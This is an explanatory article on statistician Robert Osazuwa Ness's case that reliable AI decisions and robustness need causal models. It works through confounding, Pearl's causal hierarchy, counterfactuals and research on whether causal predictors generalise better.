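# Robert Osazuwa Ness on why robust, trustworthy AI needs causal models

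## Who Robert Osazuwa Ness is and the causal terms the argument uses

Robert Osazuwa Ness is a statistician who studies causal reasoning in artificial intelligence. He is a Senior Researcher at Microsoft Research, founded the teaching site Altdeep and wrote the textbook *Causal AI* (2025). His field is causal inference, the part of statistics used to work out what affects what. He has spent much of his career trying to combine it with machine learning, in which computers learn patterns from data.

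Ness argues that correlations in data are not enough to determine what an action would do, or what would have happened had something been different. Correlations can also stop holding when conditions differ from those a system learned from, which researchers call distribution shift. He concludes that reliable decisions and explanations need causal assumptions as well as data.

Ness is categorical about the limits of data but more careful about changed conditions. In *Identification and the causal hierarchy* (2023), his tutorial for a one-week school in France, he says that some causal problems "can't be solved even with infinite data" unless someone supplies causal assumptions. In the Causal Bandits Podcast episode *Causal Models, Biology, Generative AI & RL* (2024), he said that causal knowledge adds little to reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) unless the system has to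 act in circumstances absent from its training data.

Some of the more sweeping versions of the argument come from other people, though Ness has used similar language. The publisher, Manning, advertises *Causal AI* by saying that traditional machine learning models "can't answer causal questions". The researcher Karen Sachs, whom Ness credits with getting him through his PhD, wrote in an endorsement that causality makes models "more robust and capable of reasoning, explaining, and adapting". Ness opened a draft of his first chapter, *Introduction to causal AI*, with a list of topics that includes how causal AI "is robust, explainable, and increases value".

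### From cell biology to Microsoft Research

Ness earned his PhD in statistics at Purdue University. He told Causal Bandits Podcast that he had considered financial engineering but felt that financial markets "lacked a certain type of anchor in reality". A model of a cell is also only an approximation, but it approximates a real cell. He worked on reconstructing signal transduction pathways, the chains of molecular interactions through which a cell passes on a signal, from measurements of single cells. New instruments could measure many variables at once at a reasonable cost, and causal discovery algorithms could use such data to produce a diagram of which molecules affect which others.

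He soon faced the question of how anyone would use the diagram. The laboratory researchers wanted to find biomarkers or new drugs, or to learn whether the cell had a signalling pathway they had missed, and the diagram was at best a step towards those goals. Ness therefore moved towards Bayesian experimental design, a family of methods that express a researcher's uncertainty as probabilities and use them to decide what to measure next and how much of it. According to Microsoft Research, his dissertation was on Bayesian active learning for causal discovery. In active learning, the algorithm helps choose the data it learns from.

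Ness also needed a way to tell whether a learned graph was right. In early papers in the area, researchers tested their algorithms on systems whose true graph was already known and measured how far the learned graph differed from it. A laboratory can't do this with a system nobody has mapped. Ness let biologists include what they already knew, for instance that one protein never interacts with another, and looked for mathematical guarantees that more data would at least move the analysis towards the right answer. So even in this early work, he judged a causal model by the decision it served and treated knowledge from outside the data as a proper part of the analysis.

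Ness then worked as a research engineer at AI start-ups, including Gamalon, and taught at Northeastern University. In a welcome note to early readers of Manning's *Causal AI*, he recalls his surprise at how technology companies approached causal inference. They had hired economists to do it, and newcomers faced "a laundry list of applied statistical and econometric methods". Learning the list felt Sisyphean to him, even with a statistics doctorate and years of causal work. The courses he sold through Altdeep taught causal inference to engineers through code and simulation instead.

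By February 2023 he was a senior researcher at Microsoft Research. He taught that September at *Tools for Causality* (2023), a French school whose programme lists him in Microsoft's Societal Resilience group. He now works in the AI Interaction and Learning group, where he studies how causal structure can improve the learning, evaluation and control of AI systems.

### Where Ness has made the case

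His statements are spread over a book, teaching materials and interviews.

- 27 January 2020: the machine learning podcast TWIML released *Causality 101 with Robert Ness* (2020), on what causal models do better than non-causal ones. Ness was then at Gamalon.
- Early 2020: TWIML ran a study group around his six-module course, *Causal Modeling in Machine Learning*. In *Introduction and overview*, the opening of a set of course notes, Ness names three practical needs behind the subject: better experiments on online platforms, better machine learning in production, and decision-making agents that can reason causally.
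- 14 February and 17 July 2023: he returned to TWIML for *AI Trends 2023* (2023) and *Are LLMs Good at Causal Reasoning?* (2023). Both interviews took up large language models (LLMs), the text-generating neural networks behind ChatGPT.
- September 2023: he taught at the school in France and wrote the tutorial on the causal hierarchy.
- 12 November 2023: he recorded the Causal Bandits interview, which came out in 2024.
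- Early 2025: Manning published *Causal AI*. Manning dates it to January, and O'Reilly's listing to February.
- 23 July 2025: the podcast Learning Bayesian Statistics released *Causal AI & Generative Models, with Robert Ness*.
- 29 July 2025: another podcast released SuperDataScience's *Causal AI, with Dr. Robert Usazuwa Ness*, in which he goes through the basic terms at length.
- 2026: his Microsoft Research profile lists *Multiverse Mechanica*, a paper with Ricardo Cannizzaro, Yunshu Wu and Lars Kunze, accepted to the machine learning conference ICLR. It concerns AI systems that learn the mechanics of a game from counterfactual versions of the game's world. The profile also gives his current aim as making complex models "more interpretable, reliable, and scientifically grounded".

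### Why he wrote the book

The idea came from a short passage in *The Book of Why*, a popular account of causal inference by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. As Ness retold it to SuperDataScience, a household robot vacuums in the morning and wakes its owner. The owner is upset, and the robot has to understand why before it can improve its behaviour. Ness thought it was a cool example but asked, "Well, yeah, and? What else?" He wanted a book that treated making such a robot as an engineering problem, with the algorithms written in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks.

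The robot's task differs from the usual work of causal inference, such as finding out whether a vaccine proposed in a pandemic works. People need a true answer to that question, and the burden of proof is high. Cognitive scientists instead try to write algorithms that reason about causes as people do, for example when someone sees debris on a floor and infers whether the dog or the child knocked it off the table. Ness is interested in both. An estimate of a vaccine's effect is reliable if it is correct, whereas a model of human reasoning is reliable if it agrees with what people conclude. Ness told the Causal Bandits Podcast that such a model might also have to reproduce people's biases, which an engineer could later want to remove.

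His other motive was the gap between causal reasoning and deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He thought the two fields obviously belonged together, and he says in the book's preface that it made no sense to him that people often presented them as being at odds. Deep generative models (the kind that produce text and images) and causal graphs both developed from probabilistic graphical models, and in his view the easy connections between them had been "left to rot on the vine".

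A Bayesian network is the classic example of that ancestor, and Pearl was a major contributor to its theory. The network is a diagram in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The arrows may only describe how information about one variable bears on another, but if the modeller takes each arrow to mean that one variable affects another, the network becomes a causal model. Machine learning researchers and statisticians had meanwhile built languages such as BUGS, Stan and Pyro, in which users write a model of this kind as a program and the software does much of the statistical calculation. Pyro also allows neural networks inside the model, so a variable can be an image or a sound recording as well as a number in a table.

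These languages can represent latent variables, which are unmeasured variables that influence the data. Ness thinks causal inference moved away from generative models partly because earlier ones handled latent variables badly. He told SuperDataScience that this is "no longer an issue". That would be too strong if it meant that software can make up for a missing measurement. When Ness removes one common cause from the data in his own tutorial's main example, the causal graph and the remaining data no longer determine the effect, however many observations there are.

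### Causal models, graphs and confounders

Ness defines a causal model as "any model that allows you to model intervention." Intervening means setting a variable from outside, as an experimenter does, instead of observing the value it happens to take.

One of his examples is a new exercise supplement. Does it build muscle? The people who already take it may also go to the same gym and follow the same diet. A simple causal graph for the question has three arrows:

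- diet → supplement use
- diet → muscle gain
- supplement use → muscle gain

Arrows in such a graph run from cause to effect and never form a loop, so it is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Diet is a confounder here, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Even if the supplement had no effect, its users could still gain more muscle than other people because they eat better. In conversation Ness sometimes reserves the word "confounder" for common causes that nobody has measured, which are harder to deal with.

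Pearl's notation distinguishes observing that something happened from making it happen. P(muscle gain | supplement = yes) is the probability of muscle gain among people who take the supplement. P(muscle gain | do(supplement = yes)) is the probability if somebody made everyone take it. To get the second probability from the graph, the modeller deletes every arrow that points into supplement use, sets supplement use to "yes" and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Diet still affects muscle but no longer affects who takes the supplement, so the part of the correlation that came from diet disappears. A randomised experiment does the same thing physically by using a coin toss to decide who gets the supplement.

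Ness calls the randomised experiment the gold standard because it needs few causal assumptions about the treatment and the outcome. But some experiments are too expensive, and others are unethical, such as giving pregnant women caffeine to see whether they miscarry. In these cases, a modeller can state what affects what and use a causal model to "simulate what would happen if those assumptions were true". Ness says this is "not a free lunch", since the modeller has to supply the assumptions. If they are false, the simulation can be wrong.

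### The three levels of question

A counterfactual is a question about what would have happened in an already observed case if something had been different. Pearl's causal hierarchy puts associations at the bottom, interventions in the middle, and counterfactuals at the top. Ness explained the top two levels on SuperDataScience with questions about a vaccine. He described association only as "plain old vanilla statistics and correlation land".

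| Level | Vaccine question | Data at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do vaccinated people get sick less often than unvaccinated people? | Records of who took the vaccine and who got sick |
| Intervention | If I get vaccinated, will that stop me from getting sick? | A randomised trial |
| Counterfactual | I didn't get vaccinated and I got sick. Would I have got sick had I been vaccinated? | Both outcomes for the same person, which almost never exist |

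The intervention and counterfactual questions both concern the chance of getting sick after vaccination. Ness explains that the counterfactual question includes extra evidence. It is about a person who did not take the vaccine and got sick, so the imagined vaccination conflicts with what happened. This evidence can change the answer, because someone who got sick may have been more exposed to the disease than most people, and the vaccine might then have done less for them than it does on average.

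A textbook example shows how much the two answers can differ. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a fair coin toss correctly, and you call heads and lose. The interventional effect of calling tails instead of heads is zero, because either call wins half the time and pays $5,000 on average. The counterfactual effect is $10,000, because your loss shows that the coin landed tails, so calling tails would have won.

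Working that out requires more than an arrow from "call" to "prize". You also need the rule that the prize is paid when the call matches the coin, and the assumption that the coin would have landed the same way whatever you had called. A structural causal model supplies both. It consists of a causal graph, a set of outside factors (here, how the coin lands) and a rule for each variable that determines its value from its causes and the outside factors. For a vaccine, the corresponding rule is much harder to know. Ness says that the more interesting counterfactual questions usually require assumptions about mechanism in addition to the graph, such as the assumption that raising a cause only moves its effect in one direction.

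Counterfactual data exist when someone controls the whole process. Ness's example in *Identification and the causal hierarchy* is a cloud computing company that allocates its resources by a complicated but fixed policy. The company can use its logs to simulate what the allocation would have been under a different policy or different demand.

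## Why data alone cannot answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals

Ness's main teaching example is an online role-playing game. Players can go on side quests, which are small missions outside the main story, and can buy virtual items with real money. The company's managers want to know whether side quests make players spend more. If so, they will change the game so that players do more side quests.

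Many players belong to guilds, groups that pool their resources and play together. Guild members may go on more quests because they go together, and they may spend differently because they share what they buy. Guild membership is therefore a confounder, and the causal graph has three arrows:

- guild membership → side quests
- guild membership → spending
- side quests → spending

Here are some invented figures for 1,000 players, with average spending per player:

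| | Many side quests | Few side quests |
|---|---|---|
| Guild members | 400 players, $80 | 100 players, $100 |
| Other players | 100 players, $20 | 400 players, $40 |
| Everyone | 500 players, $68 | 500 players, $52 |

Players who do many quests spend $16 more than players who do few, so the managers might decide to promote quests. But among both guild members and non-members, players who do many quests spend $20 less than those who do few. The overall averages show the opposite because guild members spend more than other players, and they make up 80% of the players who do many quests but only 20% of those who do few.

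To estimate what would happen if the company set the number of quests itself, an analyst can use the adjustment formula:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ<sub>z</sub> E[Y | X = x, Z = z] P(Z = z)

Here X is side quests, Y is spending and Z is guild membership. The formula takes the average spending in each group and weights it by the group's share of all players. Half of the players are in guilds, so the results are:

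- Many quests for everyone: 0.5 × $80 + 0.5 × $20 = $50
- Few quests for everyone: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $40 = $70

If the graph is right, promoting quests would lose the company money. A randomised test would show the same thing, but the company would have to push quests on players who don't want them. However, Ness told the Causal Bandits Podcast that comparing raw averages often leads to the right action even when the estimated size of the effect is wrong.

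### Ness's workflow

Ness described to SuperDataScience the workflow that most newcomers to causal inference learn first:

1. **Question.** The analyst states the effect of interest, such as the effect of side quests on spending.
2. **Graph.** The analyst writes down what they believe causes what, including causes that nobody measured. An LLM can propose a graph, but someone still has to judge it.
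3. **Identification.** The analyst checks whether the graph and the measured variables are enough to determine a single answer. Free software such as y0 and DoWhy can do this automatically.
4. **Estimation.** The analyst picks a statistical method, such as linear regression, and calculates the effect. The choice involves ordinary statistical trade-offs, because by this point "you've already done all the causal heavy lifting".
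5. **Sensitivity checks.** The analyst tests how much the result would change if some assumptions were false, for example if the graph left out a confounder. DoWhy calls this step refutation.

The graph also determines which variables to adjust for, and adjusting for more of them isn't always better. Suppose quests wear out players' weapons and players then buy new ones. Wear is part of how quests affect spending, so adjusting for it would remove some of the effect the managers want to measure.

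### Why more rows cannot replace a missing column

Suppose the company never recorded who was in a guild, so it has data only on quests and spending. The same data could come from the game above, in which quests lower spending by $20, or from a game in which guilds make no difference and quests raise spending by $16. Data from another ten million players would make the $68 and $52 averages more precise, but both explanations would still fit.

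*Identification and the causal hierarchy* compares answering questions about interventions and counterfactuals from data alone to recovering two numbers from their sum. A neural network can easily learn to add two numbers, but no network can learn to recover them from the total, even with billions of examples, because a sum of 7 could be 3 + 4 or 2 + 5.

Sometimes the analyst can at least calculate a range for the effect, which is called partial identification. If no player ever spends more than $200, the 500 players who did few quests might have spent anything from $0 to $200 each had they done many, and the 500 who did many might have spent anything in that same range had they done few. The effect of quests could then be anything from −$92 to +$108. Data on more players would not narrow that range much, since nearly all of its width comes from unobserved outcomes.

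Adding a column to the data can help. The obvious choice is guild membership, but an instrument or a mediator can also help. An instrument changes how many quests players do and affects spending only through quests, such as a randomly sent invitation. Analysts usually need further assumptions to get an average effect from an instrument. A mediator is a step between quests and spending. If the whole effect passes through a measured mediator, and the hidden confounder doesn't affect the mediator directly, the analyst can estimate the effect with a method called front-door adjustment.

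Ness helped to test this reasoning in cell biology, where researchers often can't measure every molecule in a pathway. In *Do-calculus enables estimation of causal effects in partially observed biomolecular pathways*, Mohammad-Taheri, Zucker and colleagues (2022) studied models that include the unmeasured molecules as latent variables. They used Pearl's do-calculus, three rules for turning an expression about interventions into one about observed data wherever the graph allows it. They proved that if the do-calculus can identify an effect, the model's estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate, even if the model has the wrong number of latent variables. In a simulation where an unmeasured factor influenced both the cause and the outcome, the estimates approached the truth with more data only after the researchers added a measured mediator. The team also ran four case studies on simulated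 data and two on real data from the bacterium *E. coli*. In both *E. coli* studies the predictions covered the results of real interventions, although each study had only two experimental measurements for comparison. The method needs a correct graph of the measured variables. Ness told the Causal Bandits Podcast that the result was "not a big deal" to causal inference specialists, but useful to people who already build latent variable models and want to know when they can use them for causal questions.

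### The causal hierarchy theorem

The three levels of the causal hierarchy can give very different answers about the same system. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and kills everyone else. Doctors mostly give it to patients with a symptom that only resistant people have.

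- **Association:** 74% of patients who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who don't.
- **Intervention:** If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive. If nobody did, 40% would.
- **Counterfactual:** Of the patients who died without the drug, about 2% would have lived if they had taken it.

The authors calculated all three from a complete structural causal model. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns what someone could work out from data without knowing the model. It covers structural causal models with no causal loops and finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values.

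In the theorem, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one in a particular model if every model that agrees with that model on all lower-level facts also agrees with it on all higher-level facts. If the intervention level collapsed to the association level, for example, perfect knowledge of the correlations would be enough to work out the effect of every intervention. The theorem states that the set of models in which any such collapse occurs has measure zero, which means that the probability of drawing such a model at random from any smooth distribution is zero.

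That is exactly what "almost always" means in the common summary that the levels are almost always separate. One exception is when X is a fair coin toss and Y always copies X. Observations and experiments together then settle every counterfactual question about X and Y. But Bareinboim and colleagues also show that correlations alone are never enough to settle every question about interventions, so the exceptions all concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals.

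Ness's tutorial describes the exceptions as so rare that they are "practically unimportant". This goes further than the mathematics, because engineers don't choose their designs at random, and a light that always follows its switch is much like the coin example. Still, the result doesn't depend on one way of measuring rarity. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved a version that uses topology instead of probability. They found that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, a topologist's term for a very small set.

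The theorem means that some higher-level questions cannot be answered from lower-level data alone. Others may be, and analysts can also add assumptions, so causal inference is still possible. Answering a question at one level requires knowledge from that level or above, such as the game's causal graph.

### Why a perfect trial may not answer a counterfactual question

Suppose researchers run a huge randomised trial of a vaccine, and half of the people in each arm fall ill. At least two different worlds could produce this result. In World A, the vaccine does nothing. In World B, it protects everyone who would have fallen ill without it and makes everyone else ill.

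| Type of person | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill with or without the vaccine | 50% | 0% |
| Well with or without the vaccine | 50% | 0% |
| Ill only without the vaccine | 0% | 50% |
| Ill only with the vaccine | 0% | 50% |

Now take a patient who did not get the vaccine and fell ill. Would the vaccine have kept them well? In World A, the answer is certainly no. In World B, it is certainly yes. A bigger trial could not tell the two worlds apart, because each person is either vaccinated or not, and the researchers never see the other outcome. (This is a variation on an example of Pearl's, which Bareinboim and colleagues tell about a patient who took a treatment and died.)

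An assumption about how the vaccine works can settle the question. One such assumption is that it never causes illness in anyone who would otherwise have stayed well. This rules out World B, where half of the population falls ill only with the vaccine, and every mixture of the two worlds. Under this assumption, the half of the vaccinated arm that fell ill would also have fallen ill without the vaccine. The same share of the unvaccinated arm fell ill, so the vaccine prevented no illness and would not have helped our patient.

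Ness calls this one-directional assumption monotonicity. World A and World B both fit a graph with an arrow from vaccination to illness, so the arrow doesn't distinguish between them. A trial can sometimes show that monotonicity is false, for instance if more people fall ill in the vaccinated arm, but the trial above can't show that it is true.

### Explaining why something happened

Ness's tutorial also places explanations at the counterfactual level. Its example is the question "why did this player have low purchases?" Answering that the player did too few side quests implies that the player would have spent more if they had done more of them.

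The probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both did happen. In Ness's example on SuperDataScience, some people saw a Netflix promotion for a show and watched the show. The probability of necessity is then the probability that they would not have watched it without the promotion.

Suppose Netflix shows the promotion to a random half of its customers, and 30% of them watch the show, compared with 20% of the other half. If the promotion never puts anyone off, 20% of customers would watch either way and another 10% watch only because of the promotion, so the probability of necessity is 10/30, or one third. But if the promotion does put some people off, fewer than 20% would watch either way, and more of the viewers who saw it must have watched because of it. Without assuming that the promotion puts no one off,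 these results allow any probability from one third to one.

Combining experiments with observational records can narrow this kind of range. In an example from Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, a blog at UCLA, half of the population chooses to take a treatment. The outcome is good for 90% of those who take it and 10% of those who don't, and the treatment raises the average chance of a good outcome by 50 percentage points. These figures imply that between 50% and 60% of people would do well with the treatment and badly without it.

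The draft first chapter from Manning lists algorithmic fairness as one reason to care about causal AI. Bareinboim and colleagues connect counterfactuals to the study of unfair decisions, and ask whether someone who got a promotion would still have got it if they had been a different gender. A difference in promotion rates between men and women does not answer that question, because other causes may contribute to the difference.

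### Must one know the answer before starting?

In the 2025 SuperDataScience interview, the host read out a question from Doug McLean, lead data scientist at the British food company Greggs. McLean was "really stumped" by causal modelling because "it seems you need to know what to expect first".

Ness replied that the analyst has to think about the process that produced the data, which can frustrate people who had no say in how their company collected it. The analyst has to supply assumptions, which is what Ness meant by "not a free lunch", but he said "it's not asking you to know the answer". Some questions need only a few assumptions, and others need more.

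The game example supports this reply. The three arrows would be the same whether quests raised spending, lowered it or had no effect, so the analyst still needs data to find out which is true. The analyst would assume the answer only by leaving out the arrow from quests to spending. As Bareinboim and colleagues point out, the assumptions in a causal graph lie in its missing arrows.

However, the answer can still depend on the graph. Suppose that players join guilds because of friends they make on side quests. The first arrow now runs from quests to guild membership, so joining a guild is part of how quests affect spending. The analyst should not adjust for guild membership, and the right estimate is the raw difference of +$16. The company gets the opposite advice from the same three columns of data on the same 1,000 players. Testing the correlations cannot show which graph is correct, because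 each graph has an arrow between every pair of variables and is therefore compatible with any pattern of correlation.

Analysts can test some causal graphs against data. A graph with no arrow between two variables may imply that they will be uncorrelated once the analyst holds certain other variables fixed. If the data show a correlation anyway, something in the graph is wrong. Ness devotes a chapter to this kind of testing, according to Altdeep's *Causal AI Book* companion page. But passing the test does not prove a graph right, since different graphs can have the same implications. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) counts the need to know the graph in advance as a practical limit on the do-calculus.

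Different causal graphs can lead to similar estimates of an effect. *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery* (2026) used data from a real role-playing game to study whether early competitive play affects how long players stay. The researchers ran several algorithms that learn graphs from data. Some of the graphs looked statistically plausible but could not be used to identify the effect. Three algorithms produced different graphs that led to about the same estimate. This agreement is reassuring, but the algorithms all learned from the same data, so a confounder missing from that data could have biased all three estimates.

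In the side-quest example, the company could check whether players joined their guilds before or after they started doing many quests. It could also run a small randomised test, since one graph predicts a loss of $20 per player and the other a gain of $16. If it can do neither, it should report both estimates. Averaging them with equal weight would give an effect of −$2, which is wrong under either graph.

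## Whether causal models are needed for robustness and good decisions

A system that only makes predictions may never have to work out what an action would do. Supporters of causal AI argue that it still needs causal knowledge to keep working when conditions change. Chauhan, Dhami and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond correlations* that AI built on correlations "often fails when confronted with distribution shifts". Ness makes a related claim in the first chapter of his book, Manning's *Why causal AI*, which has a section headed "More robust, decomposable, and explainable models".

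### Stable mechanisms

The argument assumes that the processes linking causes to effects are separate from each other, so that a change in one usually leaves the rest alone. Suppose an illness gives 90% of the people who have it a certain symptom, and 10% of healthy people have the same symptom for other reasons. Half of the patients at one hospital are ill, but only a tenth of the patients at another. Out of 1,000 patients at each:

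| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with the symptom | 450 | 90 |
| Healthy, with the symptom | 50 | 90 |
| Chance that a patient with the symptom is ill | 90% | 50% |

A predictor trained at the first hospital would still estimate a 90% chance of illness for patients with the symptom at the second hospital, where the correct figure is 50%.

There are two ways to split the probabilities into parts:

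- **From cause to effect:** P(illness) × P(symptom | illness)
- **From effect to cause:** P(symptom) × P(illness | symptom)

Both versions give the right totals at either hospital. But when P(illness) falls from 50% at the first hospital to 10% at the second, only that part of the cause-to-effect version changes, while both parts of the other version change. An engineer can therefore repair the cause-to-effect version by replacing one number, which is a benefit of a decomposable model. The second hospital may not need to diagnose anyone to find that number. If 18% of its patients have the symptom, the share who are ill, p, must satisfy 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.18, so p is 10%.

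In an early draft of the chapter, Manning describes a "concrete example of the causal modeling workflow" that uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. A causal model of such images could have one part for how often people write each digit and another for how a digit becomes marks on paper. If someone moved the model from postcodes to shop prices, where 9 is more common, only the first part would need new data.

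The repair depends on knowing the direction of causation. Suppose the first hospital's training data were identical but recorded exposure to a chemical that causes the illness, instead of a symptom. If 18% of the second hospital's patients had been exposed and nothing else had changed, an exposed patient there would still have a 90% chance of being ill, and the old predictor would be right.

The repair also fails if the mechanism changes. Suppose many patients at the second hospital take a drug that hides the symptom, so that only 45% of the ill have it. Of 1,000 patients, 45 ill people and 90 healthy people now have the symptom, so the chance of illness given the symptom is 33%. If the engineer had updated only the prevalence, the model would give 50%. The engineer could also update the rate of the symptom among the ill, but would have to know that it had changed.

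### Wrong estimates and right decisions

Ness told the Causal Bandits Podcast that it is easy to invent a case in which E[Y | do(x)] and E[Y | x] differ, but harder to find one in which the action that maximises one doesn't maximise the other. He had no figure for how often the same action maximises both.

The role-playing game from the previous section can show both possibilities. In the original version, players who did many quests spent $16 more on average, although quests actually lowered spending by $20. Now change only the spending of players who do many quests, to $110 in guilds and $50 outside them:

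| | Many quests | Few quests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average among players who chose this | $98 | $52 | +$46 |
| Average if the company set it for everyone | $80 | $70 | +$10 |

The raw comparison exaggerates the benefit more than fourfold, but promoting quests is the right choice either way.

In both versions of the game, confounding adds $36 to the difference in spending, because guild members spend $60 more than other players and are 60 percentage points more common among players who do many quests. The raw comparison therefore leads to the wrong action only if quests actually lower spending by less than $36, as they did in the original version.

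The size of the effect matters again once an action has a cost. If promoting quests cost $20 per player, the company would expect a profit of $26 per player based on the raw figures but would actually lose $10 per player.

### When reinforcement learning needs causal knowledge

Ness applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Conventional systems put everything they track about the world into a single description called the state, and learn which actions earn the most reward in each state. Ness says this is usually good enough, because it is often easier to collect data from more states than to work out the causal relations inside them.

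When the podcast's host suggested that reward is therefore not enough, Ness replied that it "probably is enough for a lot of things". He has heard many causal inference researchers point to a case where ignoring causal details leads to trouble, even though the standard method may work very well on most practical problems. He thinks they need to find valuable practical problems that require a causal model. Finding them takes a lot of domain knowledge, and researchers have little incentive to do it when they can publish a paper on a toy example.

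Ness thinks the easiest gain from causal models is sample efficiency, meaning that a system learns from less data. Causal assumptions let it draw conclusions that statistical patterns alone would not support. People do something similar when they learn from events they have only read about or imagined. Causal methods can also help with credit assignment, the problem of working out why a series of actions led to a particular result.

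Ness thinks that even in circumstances missing from the training data, causal knowledge helps a system choose the best action only if the causal details change which action is best. He says these details rarely seem to matter in textbook problems, but he expects them to matter in practical systems whose engineers cannot generate training data for every situation.

### Do robust agents have to learn causal models?

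Some systems cope with new conditions even though nobody gave them a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that such a system must have learned one if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes.

Their agent observes some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. The environment then changes, for example when someone sets a variable to a fixed value, moves an object or adds noise. The agent is told what has changed but cannot retrain. If it still makes the best decision after every such change and every random mixture of them, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that affect its score.

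The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, a doctor might treat patients who have the symptom whenever they are more likely to be ill than healthy. With the figures above, the doctor should stop treating them once fewer than 10% of all patients are ill. Someone who saw the doctor switch at exactly 10% could work out that the symptom is nine times as common among the ill as among the healthy. Richens and Everitt combine many such switching points to recover the whole model.

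If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with a nearly correct causal model can find nearly optimal decisions after these changes.

The assumptions are demanding. The changes must cover every variable in the environment, including ones the agent cannot see. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of change may therefore need only part of a causal model, or none. The second hospital's predictor, for example, only has to cope with a new prevalence. The agent's decision also must not affect the environment, which fits diagnosis from a scan but not a robot moving around a room, though Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the proof. The result holds for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy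 theorem.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that do affect their environment. Here a world model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The agent has to achieve goals made up of several steps. If n is the greatest number of steps and the agent's chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, an observer can recover each probability P from the agent's behaviour with an error of at most

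√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If an agent can pursue goals of up to 101 steps and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, an observer could recover a transition probability of 50% to within 10 percentage points. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole environment, that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and that its transition probabilities never change. Agents that care only about the immediate result of an action need no world model.

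In the terms used here, this world model is causal with respect to the agent's own actions, because it predicts what happens when the agent sets them. It need not include the causal relations between other variables. Richens and colleagues show that when two variables change in the same time step, the causal arrow between them can point either way without affecting the agent's ability to reach new goals. Adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

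### Written and learned causal models

Neither proof means that engineers have to draw a causal graph. Both apply however the agent was trained, so a neural network could meet the requirement with a causal model that nobody wrote down. Richens and Everitt mention a network that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match, even for board positions outside the training data.

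A learned model still needs a source of causal information. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. The symptom and the chemical exposure produced the same table at the first hospital, so a network trained on that table alone could not tell them apart. Records from several hospitals, experiments, or additional assumptions might help.

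This limits how far the proofs support Ness's case. They support the claim that very robust agents must have causal knowledge, but not the further claim that people should write that knowledge in, which depends on whether training can supply it more easily. A practical advantage of a written graph is that people can read it and replace one part. Richens and Everitt's proof suggests that people could also extract such a graph from a sufficiently robust agent, but their experiments did this only in small simulated environments.

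### Tests on real data

One simple way to use causal knowledge is to train a predictor only on features that cause the outcome. In theory, the relationship between an outcome and its full set of direct causes should stay the same when other things change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained predictors on some groups of people or institutions and tested them on others.

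For each task, they used research and expert advice to pick features that almost certainly affect the outcome, plus a broader set of "arguably causal" ones. In the diabetes task, the causal features included education and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure was in neither set because it is more likely to be a result of diabetes.

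Predictors that used every available feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new groups. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal predictors when moved to new groups. The causal predictors lost less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital. They did so by predicting the more common outcome for everyone. Five tasks had features caused by the outcome, and adding those features improved accuracy on new groups in all five. Training methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

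The causal predictors were weak partly because they had little information. In the hospital deaths task, they used only 5 of the 7,491 features. However, the arguably causal set had 1,445 in that task and still did not beat using all the features.

Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory but cast doubt on whether its assumptions are realistic. The theory guarantees the smallest worst-case error when features can change by any amount, as long as the data include all the direct causes and the mechanism stays fixed, but it does not guarantee the best result when changes are mild. Mechanisms can also vary by place. Nastl and Hardt note that smaller classes may improve teaching in Tennessee but do much less in California.

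In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied by re-examining three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal had some of the least stable relationships with the outcome, while many of the other features barely shifted. They concluded that the labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders. In their simulation, the causal predictor did worse than the alternative when the other features kept their relationship with the outcome, and better when that relationship reversed.

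When a non-causal link changes only moderately, a predictor that uses every feature can still beat one that uses only causes. Suppose an outcome depends linearly on one causal feature and is also linked to one other, independent feature. If only the second link changes, the predictor that uses both features does better until that link falls below half its original strength.

The reply is a fair defence of the theory, but it makes it harder to use. If experts and published research cannot reliably identify the stable features, an engineer has little assurance that a feature labelled "causal" will be stable.

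Some tests have favoured causal methods. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports a causally designed method that only matched its competitors on average but did best in the worst domain, as the theory would predict. In *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024), most existing methods did about as well as standard training on WILDS, a difficult set of benchmarks, but the paper's causally guided method beat the previous leader on three of four datasets. In both papers, the researchers tested their own method.

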